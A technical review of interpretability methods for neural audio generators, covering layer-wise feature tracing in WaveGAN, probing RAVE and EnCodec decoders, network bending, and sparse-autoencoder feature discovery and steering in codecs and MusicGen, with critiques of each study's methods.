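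No published study seems to have calculated Sobol indices, which divide an output's variance among the inputs, for the latents of a neural audio generator. *Automated Parameter Sensitivity Ranking in Audio Synthesis* uses a Sobol sequence, a way of spacing test values evenly, but does not compute the indices. *Automatic Speech Recognition Advancements for Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2024) does compute them, but for the training settings of speech recognisers. *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models* (2025) found that the pitch features of Stable Audio's outputs had 1.69 times the variance of those in a reference set of recorded sounds, while the loudness features had 0.73 times. These figures compare total variance and do not divide it among the inputs.

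Grouping the latents makes the method feasible. For the whale generator, a researcher could treat each code bit as one input and all 95 noise variables as another. With the resulting six inputs, 2,500 pairs require 20,000 outputs. A large gap between a bit's total and first-order indices would show that its effect depends on the other bits or the noise, but would not identify which. The indices also have no sign, so the dose-response curve is still needed to tell whether a bit adds or removes clicks. The standard calculation assumes independent inputs, which holds for random codes and noise but often not for latents that an encoder extracts from real recordings.

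## Tracing acoustic features through the layers of a decoder

Dose-response curves and Sobol indices compare a generator's inputs with its outputs. In between, the decoder computes several layers of activations, and a researcher can record all of them. WaveGAN's generator has four hidden convolutional layers, which describe the sound at 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 positions in time. The first hidden layer has 512 feature maps, each the output of one filter, and the fourth has 64.

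### Measuring a layer as if it were sound

Beguš and Zhou reduce each layer to a single curve. They take the activations after the ReLU and average them across the layer's K feature maps at each position t:

a(t) = (1/K) Σₖ hₖ(t).

They then stretch the curve to the length of the output, save it as an audio file, and measure it with phonetics software. In the last hidden layer of the WaveGAN from the [s] experiment, the curve shows a period of hiss, a silence and a regular series of pulses, which line up with the [s], the stop consonant and the vowel in the output. Across 25 random outputs, vowel length in this layer accounted for 97% of the variance in vowel length in the output.

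Beguš and Zhou used two more generators to follow pitch and intensity further back through the layers. One was a deeper WaveGAN with nine hidden convolutional layers, trained on about 560,000 recordings of 508 English words. The other was a ciwGAN, which is closely related to the whale study's fiwGAN. Its 996 training words included forms without a copied first syllable, such as "pali", and forms with one, such as "papali". The table gives the correlation between each layer's curve and the finished sound.

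| Layer | F0, deeper WaveGAN | F0, ciwGAN | Intensity, ciwGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| One layer earlier | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Two layers earlier | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Three layers earlier | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

Intensity is still detectable in the ciwGAN's first convolutional layer, where the correlation for F0 is about zero. Beguš and Zhou conclude that the generator sets the loudness envelope early and then adds faster-changing detail, such as pitch and formants. Formants are harder to follow. In the ciwGAN's last hidden layer, the second formant correlates with the output at 0.40, but the first at −0.38.

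### Why pitch seems to disappear

A sequence of samples needs at least two samples per cycle to represent an oscillation directly, so the highest frequency it can represent, the Nyquist frequency, is half the number of samples per second. A WaveGAN output lasts 1.024 seconds, so the limits for the four hidden layers are about 31, 125, 500 and 2,000 Hz. Many voices have an F0 above 125 Hz, which the first two layers cannot represent as a wave. The loudness envelope changes only a few times a second, so even the first layer can represent it. Much of the pattern in the table therefore follows from the number of positions the designers chose for each layer and is weak evidence of what the network learned.

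The early layers must contain information about pitch despite the low correlations. The latent is the generator's only input, and each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, so the activations of the first convolutional layer determine the whole output, including its F0. A correlation of −0.02 means only that the averaged curve in that layer doesn't oscillate at a rate that follows the output's pitch.

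Beguš and Zhou acknowledge that early layers could encode F0 in a more abstract form. They argue against one such form, in which the layer oscillates at a fixed fraction of the pitch, because the correlation would then remain high. Their argument does not rule out other codes, such as one in which the strength of an activation represents the pitch. Averaging the feature maps could hide such a code. If one feature map has the value p and another has 1 − p, where p rises with pitch, their average is 0.5 at every pitch.

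Near the network's output, the correlation should be high. The last layer's filters are 25 samples long, or about 1.6 milliseconds, while a vowel with an F0 of 125 Hz repeats every 8 milliseconds. The last layer can't create that cycle alone, so the previous layer must already contain its timing. But the measured correlation for that layer was only 0.55 in the ciwGAN and 0.53 in the original WaveGAN. The shortfall gives a rough idea of how much information the averaging and the pitch tracker lose.

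Some of that loss probably comes from octave errors, which Beguš and Zhou often saw in the ciwGAN. The ReLU can cause these errors. If two feature maps carry the positive and negative halves of a sine wave s(t) (max(0, s) and max(0, −s)), their sum is |s|, which repeats twice as often as s.

The samples are also small. The F0 figures for the deeper model come from 25 outputs with ten measurements each, pooled into one correlation. If each output counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.85, and from about −0.16 to 0.59 for the correlation of 0.25. The overall decline is believable because it appears in both models, but the order of neighbouring layers is much less certain.

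### Following one latent through the network

The correlations describe random outputs, so they don't show what any one latent does. To isolate one latent's effect, Beguš and Zhou varied z₁₁, the variable linked to [s], from −15 to 5 in steps of 2 and kept the other 99 fixed. In the first convolutional layer, four values in the averaged curve grew into spikes as z₁₁ fell, while the rest barely changed. In the second layer, these spikes became a more detailed shape at the time of the [s], and by the third layer the [s] was distinct from the vowel.

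Only z₁₁ changed between these runs, so it caused the differences in every layer. The growth is unsurprising because, far outside the training range, the output of any ReLU unit that stays active grows in proportion to the latent. The growth was confined to a few positions, which is more informative. Beguš and Zhou judged this by eye from plots of one set of outputs and report that other sets looked similar.

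The experiment doesn't establish that the four spikes produce the [s], because moving z₁₁ could also change activations that later layers don't use. A researcher could test this by keeping z₁₁ inside the training range, setting those four positions to the values they take when z₁₁ is −15, and checking whether [s] appears.

Syllable copying left a less clear trace. When Beguš and Zhou raised the ciwGAN's code for copying from 0 to 2, the first layer developed a few spikes for the two vowels, but these spikes stood out less from their surroundings. Later layers showed two voiced stretches with a consonant between them.

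Beguš and Zhou also looked at the 64 feature maps of the last hidden layer separately. They generated 500 outputs with z₁₁ at −15 and 500 with it at 15, averaged each map's activity, and used an algorithm to sort the maps into two groups, a number they set in advance. One group was active almost only during the [s], and the other throughout the syllable, which suggests some specialisation. Single maps were erratic and could respond to different properties in different outputs.

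### Ten thousand units in RAVE

McCallum and Grierson keep the units separate and use many more sounds. They trained three RAVE models with 128 latent dimensions each: one on 740 string samples, one on 759 drum samples, and one on 486 vocal tracks by a single pop singer. They passed four sets of audio through each model's encoder and decoder. Three sets came from the training recordings, and the fourth consisted of sine tones at different pitches and pulse trains at different tempos. For each feature, they used 500 clips and recorded the activations of about 10,000 units across 28 convolutions in each decoder.

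They describe the link between activations and a feature with three measures. The simplest is Spearman's rank correlation for one unit. It ranks the n clips by the unit's activation and again by the feature, and compares the two rankings. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between clip i's two ranks. McCallum and Grierson drop the sign and average over units, so a unit that falls as pitch rises counts as much as one that rises.

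Even an unrelated unit will correlate somewhat with a feature by chance. Shuffling the feature labels among the clips 500 times and recalculating ρ each time showed how much. The shuffled correlations had an absolute value below about 0.088 in 95% of cases, which matches the theoretical value for 500 clips, 1.96/√499. The second measure is the percentage of units whose correlation exceeds that threshold in absolute value, which would be 5% by chance.

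The third measure uses a whole layer at once. A probe predicts the feature from all the layer's activations, and its score on clips held out from training is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. McCallum and Grierson trained both a linear probe and a small neural network, which can also use nonlinear combinations of activations.

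| Feature and audio | Mean rank correlation | Units above threshold | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, synthetic | 0.45 | 82.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pitch, natural | 0.20 | 56.4% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Tempo, synthetic | 0.76 | 91.6% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Tempo, natural | 0.20 | 59.7% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Centroid, natural | 0.31 | 69.8% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Bandwidth, natural | 0.27 | 69.9% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

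Scores for natural audio vary widely between sounds, which the averages don't show. For pitch, a linear probe scored 0.460 when the strings model processed strings, but only 0.172 when the vocals model processed vocals. The paper's summary table gives 0.17 for such matched cases, but the detailed results average 0.32. In EnCodec, the scores were 0.697 for strings and 0.189 for vocals. Part of this gap may come from the pitch labels, since the pitch of a sung phrase can change a lot within a four-second clip.

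EnCodec otherwise behaved much like RAVE. In its decoder, the mean rank correlation fell from 0.56 on synthetic sounds to 0.24 on natural ones for pitch, and from 0.66 to 0.20 for tempo. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on RAVE's variational training.

The threshold of 0.088 makes it easy for a unit to count as tracking a feature. A correlation of that size explains less than 1% of the variance in the feature's ranks, and even the average natural correlations of 0.20 to 0.31 explain only about 4% to 10%. Because the threshold is so low, some of the 73% of units that track at least three features may do so only because the features correlate with each other. Suppose a unit follows only the centroid, with a correlation of 0.31, and the centroid correlates with bandwidth at 0.5 in the recordings. The unit's expected correlation with bandwidth is then 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16, well above the threshold.

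### What the synthetic sounds vary

McCallum and Grierson interpret the near-perfect scores on synthetic sounds as evidence that RAVE represents pitch and tempo along nearly linear coordinates. But a sine tone's spectral centroid, which measures brightness, equals its frequency, so a unit that responds only to brightness would get the same score as one that responds only to pitch. Tones with several partials could separate the two if the strengths of the partials varied independently of F0.

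The pulse trains have a similar problem. A four-second clip contains four pulses at 60 beats per minute and twelve at 180. Unless the researchers scaled the pulses to compensate, average power triples, so a unit that responds to overall level would track tempo almost perfectly. In the strings model, the mean correlation with synthetic tempo was 0.945, and 99.3% of units passed the threshold. Nearly every unit could easily respond to level, but it is hard to see why so many would represent tempo.

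McCallum and Grierson suggest another explanation for the drop to 0.20 in natural music, which is that tempo is harder to infer when note onsets are irregular and instruments overlap. Both explanations could be true. Testing pulse trains with equal average power would show how much of the 0.76 remains once level no longer indicates tempo.

The experiment also varies the input recording rather than a latent. The encoder maps clips that differ in pitch to latents that can differ in many directions at once. The correlations therefore show which units respond when the music changes, but not which latent direction causes that response or which units the decoder needs to produce the pitch.

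### Shuffled labels and untrained decoders

Shuffling the labels breaks any connection between a clip and its features. A unit that beats the shuffled labels must respond to something related to the feature, but the response need not come from training. A filter with random weights shows why. If a sine tone of amplitude A and frequency f passes through a filter and then a ReLU, the average activation over time is

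A |H(f)| / π,

where |H(f)| is how strongly the filter passes that frequency. This depends on f for almost any choice of weights, so an untrained unit can correlate with pitch well above chance.

The latents that a RAVE decoder receives already carry information about pitch from the trained encoder, and even a decoder with random weights would pass some of it along. The natural control is to keep the trained encoder, give the decoder random weights, and repeat all three measurements on the same clips. McCallum and Grierson don't include this control, so they can't separate what the decoder learned from what an untrained decoder with the same architecture would show.

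The control is especially desirable because, in McCallum and Grierson's own results, the drums model's units correlated more strongly with pitch when processing strings (0.264 on average) than those of the model trained on strings (0.221). The nonlinear probe, however, favoured the strings model, by 0.619 to 0.522. McCallum and Grierson see the strong response to unfamiliar audio as evidence that the representations generalise, but it could equally be a general property of convolutional decoders whose input already contains the pitch.

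### How much of the work the probe does

A probe can also have too much capacity, which is the range of functions it can learn. A probe as powerful as the pitch tracker CREPE could get a high score from raw audio samples, even though the samples don't represent pitch in a convenient form. A probe's score on a decoder layer likewise reflects both what the layer makes easy to extract and what the probe itself computes.

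Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in language models in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe that does well on these labels can memorise words, so its score on a real property such as part of speech is weak evidence about the representation. They call the real score minus the control score selectivity.

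An audio control task could give each source recording a random "pitch" label, shared by all clips cut from it. If a probe trained on some of the clips could predict the labels of the rest, it would be recognising recordings. Shuffling labels clip by clip doesn't test for this, because clips from the same recording then get unrelated labels. McCallum and Grierson reduced the risk by drawing clips from as many files as possible, but they assigned clips to training and test sets at random rather than by file, so clips from one file could appear in both.

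They cite Hewitt and Liang's concern about probe capacity and use rank correlations partly because these need no trained probe, though a correlation can still reflect a related feature. They also keep their nonlinear probe small, with at most 64 hidden units. On natural audio it scored about 0.15 higher than the linear probe on average, so either RAVE encodes the features nonlinearly or the probe is computing part of the answer. In EnCodec the two probes scored almost the same for pitch (0.44 and 0.45), so a linear probe is enough to recover the pitch information that the nonlinear one finds.

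### The peak in the middle layers

In RAVE, the nonlinear probe scored highest in the middle layers for all four features. McCallum and Grierson tested this by fitting a curve to the scores,

R²(d) = b₀ + b₁d + b₂d²,

where d runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. A negative b₂ means that the curve bends downwards at the ends. It was negative for every combination of model, natural audio and feature, with medians of −0.38 for pitch, −0.65 for tempo, −0.29 for centroid and −0.38 for bandwidth. If such a curve peaks exactly halfway, the score at either end is lower by |b₂|/4, or about 0.10 for pitch and 0.16 for tempo.

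The rank correlations of single units had the opposite profile for pitch, centroid and bandwidth, and were highest near the ends of the decoder. McCallum and Grierson suggest that the middle layers spread a feature across many units and that later layers concentrate it in fewer. This would explain both profiles, but so would some simpler differences between layers.

A decoder can't gain information about a recording as it goes along, because everything it has comes from the latent. A rise in the probe's score towards the middle therefore means that the feature became easier to read, or that the measurement captured more of it. The study recorded each convolution before the network added back the signal that bypasses it, so a probe could miss information that took the other route. Layers also differ in size, and the study set the nonlinear probe's hidden width to

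min(64, max(8, n/8)),

where n is the number of units. A layer with 64 units gets a probe with eight hidden units, while one with 512 gets 64. Giving every layer the same number of randomly chosen units and the same probe would show how much of the peak is due to size.

McCallum and Grierson then looked for groups of units that span several layers. They divided each decoder into an early, a middle and a late section, sorted the units in each section into six clusters by their response to the clips, and compared the best cluster with the best single layer. Correlations improved reliably only for tempo, where the mean rose from 0.233 to 0.257 and the share of units above the threshold rose from 84.9% to 91.0%. The probe's score did not improve reliably for any feature.

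They explain the gain by noting that tempo unfolds over time, so layers that work at different time scales might each hold part of it. The EnCodec results don't fit this explanation well, because clustering barely changed the share of units above the threshold for tempo but raised it by about three to six percentage points for each of the other features. This could be noise, given that there was only one EnCodec model and few comparisons, but it weakens the case that tempo is special.

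### Changing activations directly

To find out whether a group of units matters, a researcher can change its activations and listen to the result. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson developed a general version of this called network bending, which inserts a function f between two layers of a trained model. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, writes the idea for a two-layer network as

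u = σ(W₂ f(σ(W₁x + b₁), y) + b₂),

where x is the input, u is the output, σ is the activation function, the W and b terms are the trained weights and offsets, and y controls the strength of the change. The trained weights stay the same.

Researchers can set a decoder's activations to zero (ablation), multiply them by a constant, or replace them with 1 or 0 depending on a threshold. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, made such changes to a spectrogram VAE that they had trained on 3,461 music tracks. They first grouped the feature maps in each decoder layer by how similar their activation patterns were, without labels. Ablating one group in the first layer removed the transients, the sharp onsets of notes and drum hits, from a reconstructed track, and doubling its activations made them stronger.

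In the third layer, weakening another group of feature maps reduced the low and middle frequencies, and strengthening it raised them. These opposite effects are better evidence that the group controls those frequencies than a single ablation, which might only have damaged the sound. But Broad and colleagues show the effects as spectrograms of one track and don't measure them. They also don't compare the groups with random sets of the same number of feature maps from the same layer, so it is unclear how specific the effects are.

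Ablating randomly chosen units can have surprisingly orderly effects. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* describes how network bending spread to DDSP models, in which a neural network controls a conventional synthesiser. In *Network Bending Neural Vocoders*, McCallum and Yee-King trained a DDSP model on about twelve minutes of unaccompanied singing by Whitney Houston. When they ablated random units in its first dense layer, the output developed a vibrato that grew stronger as they ablated more units.

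Those units weren't selected for vibrato, so the result is weak evidence that they are vibrato units. The missing activations may have disrupted the recurrent layer that follows. The effect also may not be vibrato in the strict sense. Standard DDSP models send the pitch straight to the synthesiser, so the wobble may be in loudness or timbre, and McCallum and Yee-King show a spectrogram but no pitch curve.

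Ablation can also miss units that matter. In an image model, Broad and colleagues found a group of feature maps whose removal barely changed a picture of a church, although multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees in front of it. They attribute this to redundancy. For example, if two groups each add 3 to the input of a tanh, the output is tanh(6) ≈ 1.000, and removing one group only lowers it to tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. Reversing the sign of one group instead brings the output to zero.

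An experiment on Mimi, a neural speech codec, may be another case. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* reports two informal listening tests on the tokens that enter Mimi's decoder.

*Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) concludes that Mimi's decoder relies on its codebooks jointly. Replacing the values of the first codebook with arbitrary numbers from 1 to 100 left the speech sounding very similar, but changing all eight codebooks together produced noise and unintelligible words. Changing the other seven one at a time would test this conclusion better, since one of them could be responsible for most of the damage.

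*Brave* (Manz and Grierson, 2025) presents a hardware instrument for bending RAVE, with knobs that change the weights and offsets of the model's layers. In the paper's example, shifting the offsets of the first encoder layer shortened the ringing of drum hits. One of the six test users reported that shifts in layer 17 consistently altered the rhythm. These are useful leads, but the first concerns the encoder, so it changes the latent before the decoder receives it, and the second is one person's impression.

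Setting a unit to zero has a further drawback if the unit normally stays far from zero. A unit that varies between 4 and 6 contributes a constant of about 5 to the next layer, and ablation removes that constant along with the variation. Replacing the activation with its average removes only the variation. Another option is to insert activations from a different sound. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (2025) does this in a ciwGAN, splicing and substituting parts of feature maps to test how interchangeable they are. It concludes that the model reuses similar representations for similar sounds instead of storing each word as a whole.

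To test RAVE directly, a researcher could take the units that correlate most strongly with pitch, replace their activations with averages, decode the sound, and measure pitch, level and centroid. As a control, the researcher would do the same with an equal number of random units from the same layer with similar variance. If the pitch changed only when the selected units were averaged, and level and centroid stayed the same, the correlations would have identified units that the decoder uses to produce pitch.

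## Sparse autoencoders on audio latents and activations

Replacing the activations of RAVE's pitch-tracking units would be hard to interpret if those units also carry timbre and tempo, as most of them seem to. The superposition hypothesis offers one explanation: a network can represent more features than it has coordinates if it gives each feature its own direction instead of its own coordinate. A latent or activation x is then a weighted sum,

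x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one feature, each a is that feature's strength, and m is larger than the number of coordinates n. Any single coordinate of x adds up contributions from every feature whose direction has a component along it.

At most n directions can be perpendicular in n dimensions, so the features must overlap. The overlap causes little error if few features are active at once. Two random unit vectors with 2,048 coordinates have a typical dot product of about 0.022. If a later layer estimates one feature's strength by projecting x onto its direction, 20 other active features of strength 1 add an error of about √20 × 0.022 ≈ 0.1. With 2,000 other active features, the error is about 1, as large as the strength being estimated.

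### A small example

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from many examples of x. Its encoder and decoder are

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec,

where h has more entries than x. Each entry of h is the strength of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, the sum of the entries of h, rewards using few features.

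Suppose a latent has two coordinates and must represent a drum, a flute and a voice, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The flute and voice directions have the same first coordinate, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Let the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec be these three directions, with both offsets at zero. A drum of strength 2 gives x = (2, 0), and W_enc x = (2, −1, −1). The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so h = (2, 0, 0) and x̂ = (2, 0). The SAE has identified the drum among three sounds from a two-coordinate latent and reconstructed x exactly.

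The autoencoder does worse when sounds coincide. A drum and a flute, both of strength 1, together give x = (0.5, 0.87) and h = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features but at half their true strength. The penalty also distorts strengths. With λ = 0.1, the lone drum has a loss of 0.2, and lowering its strength from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.1975, so training favours strengths below the true values. A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this distortion by keeping only the k largest entries of h and dropping the penalty.

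### SAEs on three audio latents

Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the latents of two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and of the VAE used by the text-to-music models Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm. Their 31 hours of audio was mainly pop and rock singing (11.7 hours), four-part Bach chorales (11.2) and drums (7.8), with under an hour of piano and guitar. They tried SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features and five values of λ.

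They also normalised the features, dividing h by its root mean square before decoding, because this prevented artefacts when they edited sounds. In theory, normalisation weakens the sparsity penalty, because halving every entry of h halves the penalty but leaves the normalised features, and hence the reconstruction, unchanged. Training could therefore lower the loss without switching any feature off.

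The resulting sparsity, or share of inactive features, was 0.993 to 0.999 for WavTokenizer, 0.65 to 0.98 for DiffRhythm and 0.55 to 0.95 for EnCodec. Stable Audio Open's latent has 64 numbers per frame, and even at a sparsity of 0.98, the smallest SAE describes them with about 41 active features. At 0.65 it would use about 717. Any 64 linearly independent directions can reproduce such a latent exactly, so the denser SAEs put little constraint on which features appear. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech models, left EnCodec out of its results because EnCodec's latent space was not sparse enough.

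To connect the SAE features to sound, Paek and colleagues trained linear probes to predict pitch in 66 bins, and loudness and spectral centroid in 20 bins each:

p = softmax(W f + b),

where f is the vector of normalised features. Accuracy on test data was 0.75 to 0.87 for pitch, whatever the sparsity. For loudness it was 0.56 to 0.63 with EnCodec and 0.17 to 0.49 with the other two, and for the centroid it was 0.17 to 0.46.

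Guessing uniformly would score 0.015 for pitch and 0.05 for the others, so the features clearly carry information. It is harder to say how much, because some bins probably contain far more audio than others, and Paek and colleagues do not report the score for always guessing the most common bin. Chorales and drums also make up about 60% of the audio, and a four-part chord has no single correct pitch for a tracker that returns one at a time.

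Paek and colleagues take the success of linear probes as evidence that SAE features align with human concepts, but they don't compare these probes with probes on the original latents. A linear pitch probe has about 4,200 weights on a 64-dimensional latent but over a million on 16,384 SAE features, and expanding a latent through a ReLU can make properties easier to read even with random weights. In *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes*, Ye, Zheng and Zang (2026) used a small convolutional network, without an SAE, to predict which of the 12 pitch classes were present in each frame of Stable Audio Open's latent. It achieved an F-score of 0.66 on piano recordings. The two papers' tasks differ too much to compare their scores, but pitch can evidently be read from latents without an SAE.

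### From probe weights to control vectors

Row k of the probe's weight matrix, w_k, contains each SAE feature's weight for class k, such as the note C5. Paek and colleagues use this row as a control vector. They scale it by α, add it to the features, normalise again, and decode the result with the SAE and then with the audio model.

The SAE's decoder is linear, so before the second normalisation

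W_dec(f + αw_k) + b_dec = x̂ + αW_dec w_k.

The edit therefore adds the same vector to the latent of every sound, as an edit along a direction fitted by regression would. The edit also need not be sparse, because the sparsity penalty applies to the SAE's activations and not to the probe's weights. Adding w_k can change thousands of features at once and make some of them negative, although the ReLU never outputs negative values. So a successful edit is not evidence that the SAE has a "C5 feature".

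Normalising after an edit shrinks the original features, just as rescaling a perturbed latent shrinks its other coordinates. A strong edit to pitch could therefore change the timbre through normalisation alone.

Paek and colleagues tested singing, drums and chorales, but illustrated the edits only with a chorale excerpt, at strengths from 1 to 30. They did not measure how much editing one property changed the others. That would require editing many clips for pitch, loudness and brightness, one at a time, and measuring all three properties after each edit.

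Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects of steering speakers' gender, age and accent. They trained SAEs on five codecs, including EnCodec and Mimi, and looked for features that were active more often in one group of speakers than in another. To shift a voice toward a target group, they set 30 features associated with that group to α and 30 associated with the original group to −α, but only in frames where those features were already active.

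Steering worked best for gender. Shifting female voices to male worked in all five codecs, and the reverse worked well in three but more weakly in EnCodec and DAC. Results for age and accent were less consistent, and stronger steering did not always produce a larger shift. In Mimi, steering 30 randomly chosen features per group barely changed the predicted gender, so the effect depends on which features are selected. But steering generally raised a speech recogniser's word error rate and lowered predicted sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected features do not fully isolate speaker traits. Because women's voices are higher on average, some "gender" features may be pitch features, and measuring F0 would show whether they are.

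### Does pitch settle before loudness?

Paek and colleagues also applied their probes during generation. DiffRhythm turned noise into 95 seconds of music in 32 steps, for each of 500 text prompts. At every step, the researchers passed the unfinished latent through the SAE and the probes and averaged the predictions over time. They then computed a progress score for each property,

sₜ = (1/K) Σₖ |pₜ,ₖ − p₀,ₖ| / |p_T,ₖ − p₀,ₖ|,

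where pₜ,ₖ is the average probability of class k at step t, T is the last step and K is the number of classes. They report that pitch settles first, around step 21, followed by timbre, while loudness "remains unresolved by the final step".

That last result is impossible under the formula, because the numerator and denominator are equal at t = T, so every property scores 1. The loudness curve may have been climbing steeply just before the end, which would mean that loudness changes late, but not that it is unresolved.

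Small denominators can also inflate the score. Suppose the probability of one loudness class starts at 0.010, passes through 0.031, and ends at 0.011. At 0.031 its ratio is 21, which adds more than 1 to an average over 20 classes. The score could therefore exceed 1 even if no other class had moved, although Paek and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Because the score uses absolute values, it also counts a probability that should rise by 0.02 but has fallen by 0.02 as complete. Dividing the total distance from the final distribution by the total distance at the start would avoid both problems.

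The SAEs and probes were trained on finished latents but here receive noisy ones. If the steps are evenly spaced, the latent at step 21 is still about one-third noise. A probe that tolerates noise well will give steady predictions sooner, so the order in which features settle could reflect the probes as much as the music. Pitch settles first and also has the most accurate probe.

Ye and colleagues trained their probe with added noise for this reason. Its F-score fell only from 0.66 on clean latents to 0.58 with noise of standard deviation 1. They still ignored the probe's predictions during the first 40% of generation because they considered them unreliable. Step 21 of 32 comes after that period, but Paek and colleagues' score compares the prediction at every step with the one at step 0, which is made from pure noise.

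Averaging over 95 seconds removes the timing as well. The score can show that the mix of pitches has settled, perhaps because the key has, while the melody is still changing. A more direct test would use the model's own estimate of the finished latent. A flow model predicts v = z − ε, so its estimate at time t is

ẑ = z(t) + (1 − t)v.

Someone could check the order without the SAE or the probes by decoding ẑ at each step and measuring the sound. Until then, I would treat the order as a hypothesis about DiffRhythm.

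### Finding and labelling concepts in MusicGen

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) first extracted features and then investigated what they represent, whereas probing starts from properties chosen in advance. They ran about 160,000 clips, mostly ten seconds long, through a large and a small version of MusicGen. At five depths in each, they recorded the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its result. They then trained k-sparse autoencoders on these vectors, with 4 or 32 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, and with k, the number of features active at once, set to 32 or 100.

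Keeping only the features active in 1% to 25% of validation clips left 4,697 across 40 SAEs. Of these, 2,344 came from one SAE on the second layer of the large model, and only 170 came from the small model.

Google's Gemini model proposed a label for each remaining feature based on the ten clips with the highest average activation. As an alternative, existing music classifiers supplied tags for genre, mood and instruments, and CLAP scored how well each label matched the clips. Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Others had no standard name, such as one for isolated sustained notes on any instrument.

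Eighty listeners each heard clips for ten features, chose the best of several labels and rated their confidence. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. These ratings show that listeners could find a suitable label for a feature's strongest examples, but the feature may respond to something else when it is less active.

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CosyVoice3, a speech generator that handles text and sound in one sequence, and tested feature labels on weaker examples. Gemini labelled each feature from its five strongest activations, then judged which other examples matched the label. It ranked a true example above a false one about 92% of the time for features that respond to text, but only 65% of the time for features that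 respond to sound (guessing gives 50%). Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for both labelling and scoring could inflate these figures. Automatic labels for audio features are therefore best treated as suggestions.

### Steering with MusicGen's features

To test whether features affect the music, Singh and colleagues added one feature's decoder direction to the residual stream during generation:

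x′ = x + αβd,

where d is the direction, β is the feature's highest activation on its top examples, and α was set to 1. The prompt was always "Simple melody". They then used CLAP to check whether the steered music was more similar than the unsteered music to the feature's own top ten clips.

| Layer of the large MusicGen | Features that improved, k = 32 | Features that improved, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
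| 24 | 44 of 149 (29.5%) | 96 of 408 (23.5%) |
| 36 | 39 of 135 (28.9%) | 46 of 131 (35.1%) |
| 46 | 16 of 71 (22.5%) | 27 of 177 (15.3%) |

Altogether, steering made the music more similar to the feature's own examples for 268 of 1,071 features (25%). If steering changed the music at random without damaging it, similarity would rise about half the time. Steering therefore typically moved the music away from the feature's examples, and some of the 268 improvements may be accidental. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how many improvements to expect by chance.

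Singh and colleagues did include that control in a listening test. Ten people matched a clip representing the target concept with one of three others: unsteered, steered by the feature, or steered in a random direction. They chose the feature-steered clip 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. This is good evidence that some features control what listeners hear. But the clips came from the 50 most steerable features, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

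The other 75% may still be meaningful. Steering held each feature at its maximum throughout the clip, but a feature may normally be active for only a few moments. Holding it there could by itself push the music outside its usual range. CLAP's score may also not reflect the property a feature controls. For example, a feature for isolated sustained notes could work as intended without changing the score much.

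In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) steered speaking rate in three text-to-speech models. They sped up and slowed down 500 recordings, and took the difference between the average activations for fast and slow speech as a direction v. A linear probe could distinguish fast from slow speech at nearly every depth, but changing the activations along v altered the speaking rate only in layers around the middle. So a probe can detect a feature in a layer where changing it has no effect on the output. Singh and colleagues' success rate was also lowest in the last of their three layers.

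The way of steering also matters. Adding cv at every step pushes the activation by the same amount even if it has already reached the target. Clamping instead uses

x′ = x + (c − s)v,

where s is the activation's current position along v, so the push disappears at the target. In one model, adding the vector to slow speech down made 92% of outputs run on without ending. Clamping to the same target lowered the rate from 3.54 to 2.14 words a second, and every output ended normally. Singh and colleagues added their vectors to a model that likewise builds on its own earlier output, so clamping might rescue some of the features that failed.

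### Random parts and simpler methods

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as is typical in practice, all four types explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, a k-sparse autoencoder, recovered 43%.

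Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on language models while keeping the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting weights. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the fit of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's output.

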